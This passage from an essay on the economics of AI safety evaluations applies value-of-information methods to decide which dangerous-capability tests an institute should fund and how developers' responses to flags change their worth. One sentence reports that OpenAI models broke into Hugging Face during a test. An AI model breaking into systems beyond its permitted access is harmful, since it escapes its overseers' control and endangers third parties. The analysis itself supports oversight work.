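An institute with money left over can try to improve the test or developers' response to its findings. The table starts from the original evaluation with the weaker response and shows how several changes would affect the evaluation's value, before costs.

| Change | Detection | False alarms | Response | Value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 37.5% | 14.6 | – |
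| Better detection | 95% | 10% | 37.5% | 18.0 | 3.4 |
| No false alarms | 80% | 0% | 37.5% | 18.0 | 3.4 |
| Perfect test | 100% | 0% | 37.5% | 22.5 | 7.9 |
| Doubled response | 80% | 10% | 75% | 29.3 | 14.6 |
| Better detection and doubled response | 95% | 10% | 75% | 36.0 | 21.4 |

Doubling the response adds over four times as much as raising detection to 95%, and nearly twice as much as making the test perfect. With better detection alone, the evaluation is still worth less than its cost of 20. With a full response, raising detection to 95% would add 9 instead of 3.4, because the developer would act on every extra flag.

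At a response of 37.5%, one more percentage point of response adds 0.39, while one more point of detection adds about 0.23. The two gains are equal at a response of 65%, and above that detection adds more per point. However, a point of response may cost much more to obtain than a point of detection.

Detection is often easier to improve, because an evaluator can pay for more computing. *More compute, more capability*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per task. On one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test with a lower token limit would miss those abilities. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that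 thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year. The same ability soon becomes cheaper to run, but waiting for the price to fall would delay the warning, and attackers would benefit from the lower price too.

A developer can improve its response before the test begins. METR advises companies to build safeguards before a test shows they need them, since recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. In the example, preparation that raised the response from 37.5% to 75% would be worth up to 14.6 before the test, even though the developer has only a 17% chance of seeing a flag. Using a safeguard early can also show where it blocks legitimate work, which would reduce the losses from a later hold.

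### Finding the input that matters most

The last step of the procedure asks which uncertain input deserves further research. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, recommend the *expected value of partial perfect information* (EVPPI), which is the gain from learning one input exactly while the others stay uncertain. For an input φ,

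EVPPI = E over φ { max over d of E[ NB(d, θ) | φ ] } − max over d of E[ NB(d, θ) ].

The institute's options d are to buy the evaluation or not. On present estimates it should not buy, so learning an input's value helps only if that value could make the evaluation worth more than 20. Suppose that each input is independent of the others and has two equally likely values, which average to the figure in the running example. The institute learns the value of one input before deciding whether to buy, and the developer behaves as before.

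| Input | Possible values | Value of the evaluation | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a flag | 0% or 75% | 0 or 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Prior | 5% or 15% | 5.4 or 23.8 | 1.9 |
| Loss from a dangerous release | 300 or 900 | 5.6 or 23.6 | 1.8 |
| Detection rate | 65% or 95% | 11.3 or 18.0 | 0 |
| False-alarm rate | 0% or 20% | 18.0 or 11.3 | 0 |

The institute could justify spending up to 4.6, nearly a quarter of the evaluation's price, to find out how the developer would respond. It could interview the developer's staff, examine earlier releases or ask for a draft commitment. In an ordinary sensitivity analysis, changing the detection rate moves the evaluation's value by almost 7, but the EVPPI for that input is zero because the evaluation is not worth buying at either rate.

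Learning two inputs together can be valuable even when learning either one alone is not. If the institute learned both error rates, it would have a one-in-four chance of finding 95% detection with no false alarms, in which case the evaluation would be worth 21.4. The joint EVPPI is therefore about 0.3. Jackson and colleagues similarly group the four numbers that describe how air pollution affects stroke risk, because any new data would inform all four. An analyst should group the two error rates if the same experiment would measure both.

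The order in the table depends on the invented ranges. If the institute already knew that the response was between 30% and 45%, learning its exact value would be worth nothing, because the evaluation would be worth at most 17.6.

### Ranking evaluations without trusting the price

An institute with a fixed budget mainly needs to know which evaluations to buy first, and that ranking can be right even when the estimated prices are badly wrong. Suppose it has 60 to spend on several similar releases. It can buy three of the original evaluations at 20 each, or two more thorough ones at 30 each, which flag 95% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. If developers respond fully, the three are worth 117 in total and the two are worth 105. If every developer responds at the same lower rate, both totals fall in proportion and the order stays the same.

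At a response of 37.5%, however, the totals are 44 and 39. The institute would still be right to prefer the three original evaluations, but neither purchase would be worth 60. A government therefore cannot decide how large the institute's budget should be from a correct ranking alone.

The ranking holds only if the error affects every evaluation equally. Developers patch flaws much more readily than they hold releases, so a single response rate would undervalue tests for patchable flaws. A test worth 20 with a full response and 18 with a 90% response should rank above the evaluation in the example, which falls from 39 to 14.6. An error in the loss can also change the order when tests differ in false alarms, as it did for the stricter test in the first example.

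### Decisions other than the release

So far the price includes only one release decision. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) objects to safety policies that focus on testing before public release. Such testing suits products that mainly put the customer at risk, like cars and toys, but an AI model can do harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Axios quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, as saying that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". An analyst who agrees should add decisions about training, internal use and security to the calculation.

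In the example, the developer's response makes the evaluation worth 14.6, which is 5.4 less than it costs, so its other uses need to add only 5.4 to cover the cost. Suppose that a regulator also acts on a flag and blocks 40% of whatever deployment the developer leaves in place. The developer leaves 62.5%, so the regulator blocks another 25% of the planned deployment, and blocking that much is worth 9.8. Together the two responses are worth 24.4, which is more than the evaluation costs. Valuing the regulator's response as if the developer did nothing would give 15.6, and adding that to the developer's 14.6 would count some of the prevented harm twice.

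A trial on one model can also improve decisions about later models. SecureBio suggests using one expensive trial to find cheap tests whose scores track how much a model helps people in a real laboratory. Evaluators could then run those tests on each new model. For each later model, an analyst should credit the trial only with improving on the decision that cheap tests would have supported without it, not with all the harm that the tests prevent. The scores may also track real laboratory help less closely as models and their users change.

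A study that covers several models can spread its cost across them. METR says that most of the Active Site trial's costs were fixed and that adding another model would be straightforward. If the evaluation in the example cost 20 for the first model and 2 for a second, and both developers gave the weaker response, it would be worth 29.3 and cost 22, though neither developer's release alone would justify the study. The industry has shared research costs before. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, reports in *Latest from the FMF* that it funded a large laboratory study jointly with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio.

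Hugging Face argues for publishing detailed results because developers, academics and auditors often pay separately for the same tests. Sharing results saves money, though a second independent test can still catch an error in the first. The analyst should subtract from the saving any harm caused by rivals using the published results to copy a dangerous ability.

### Guesses behind the figures

A critic could object that a value of 14.6 looks like a measurement even though most of its inputs are guesses. The Active Site survey partly supports this objection. The middle half of the respondents' estimates of outbreak risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Their median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were further off, with a median forecast of 40%.

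Budgets set without such a calculation also rest on guesses. The bill to put CAISI into law would authorise $20m a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100m. He then withdrew it and acknowledged that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed.

An institute can avoid most of the false precision by publishing break-even values for developers' response and the other inputs instead of a single price. If estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 200, though, the institute may still be unable to tell whether the evaluation is worth buying.

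### Rewarding developers who ignore findings

A harder objection is that developers would gain by ignoring flags if an institute funded only evaluations with an expected response above 51%. A developer that holds back flagged models would face tests, delays and public warnings, while one that ignores flags would avoid them. Customers might even take the lack of warnings about the second developer's models as a good sign.

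The adjusted value is therefore a poor funding rule when developers can change their behaviour to suit it. An institute can reduce the problem by valuing improvements in the developer's response separately from the evaluation, much as health economists value implementation separately from information. With the evaluation in place, raising the response from 37.5% to 100% is worth 24.4. The evaluation and a reliable commitment together have a net value of 39 − 20 = 19, so the institute should be willing to spend up to 19 to obtain the commitment. Paying the developer directly would reward its earlier indifference, so the money may do more good if spent on monitoring or legal enforcement.

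The institute could lose its access by demanding a commitment. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on companies' "good side" because companies share their models voluntarily. If a developer would hold back 60% after a flag, the evaluation is worth 3.4 after its cost. A commitment to a full hold would raise that to 19, so the institute should insist on one unless the chance of losing access is above about 82%. If the developer would hold back only 37.5%, the evaluation is worth −5.4, and the institute would lose nothing on this release by being turned away.

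It may also make sense to test some unresponsive developers at a loss, so that developers can't be sure of avoiding tests by ignoring findings. Each of these tests loses 5.4 in the example, so it would be worth running if it had at least a 22% chance of keeping one other developer from slipping from a full response to the weaker one.
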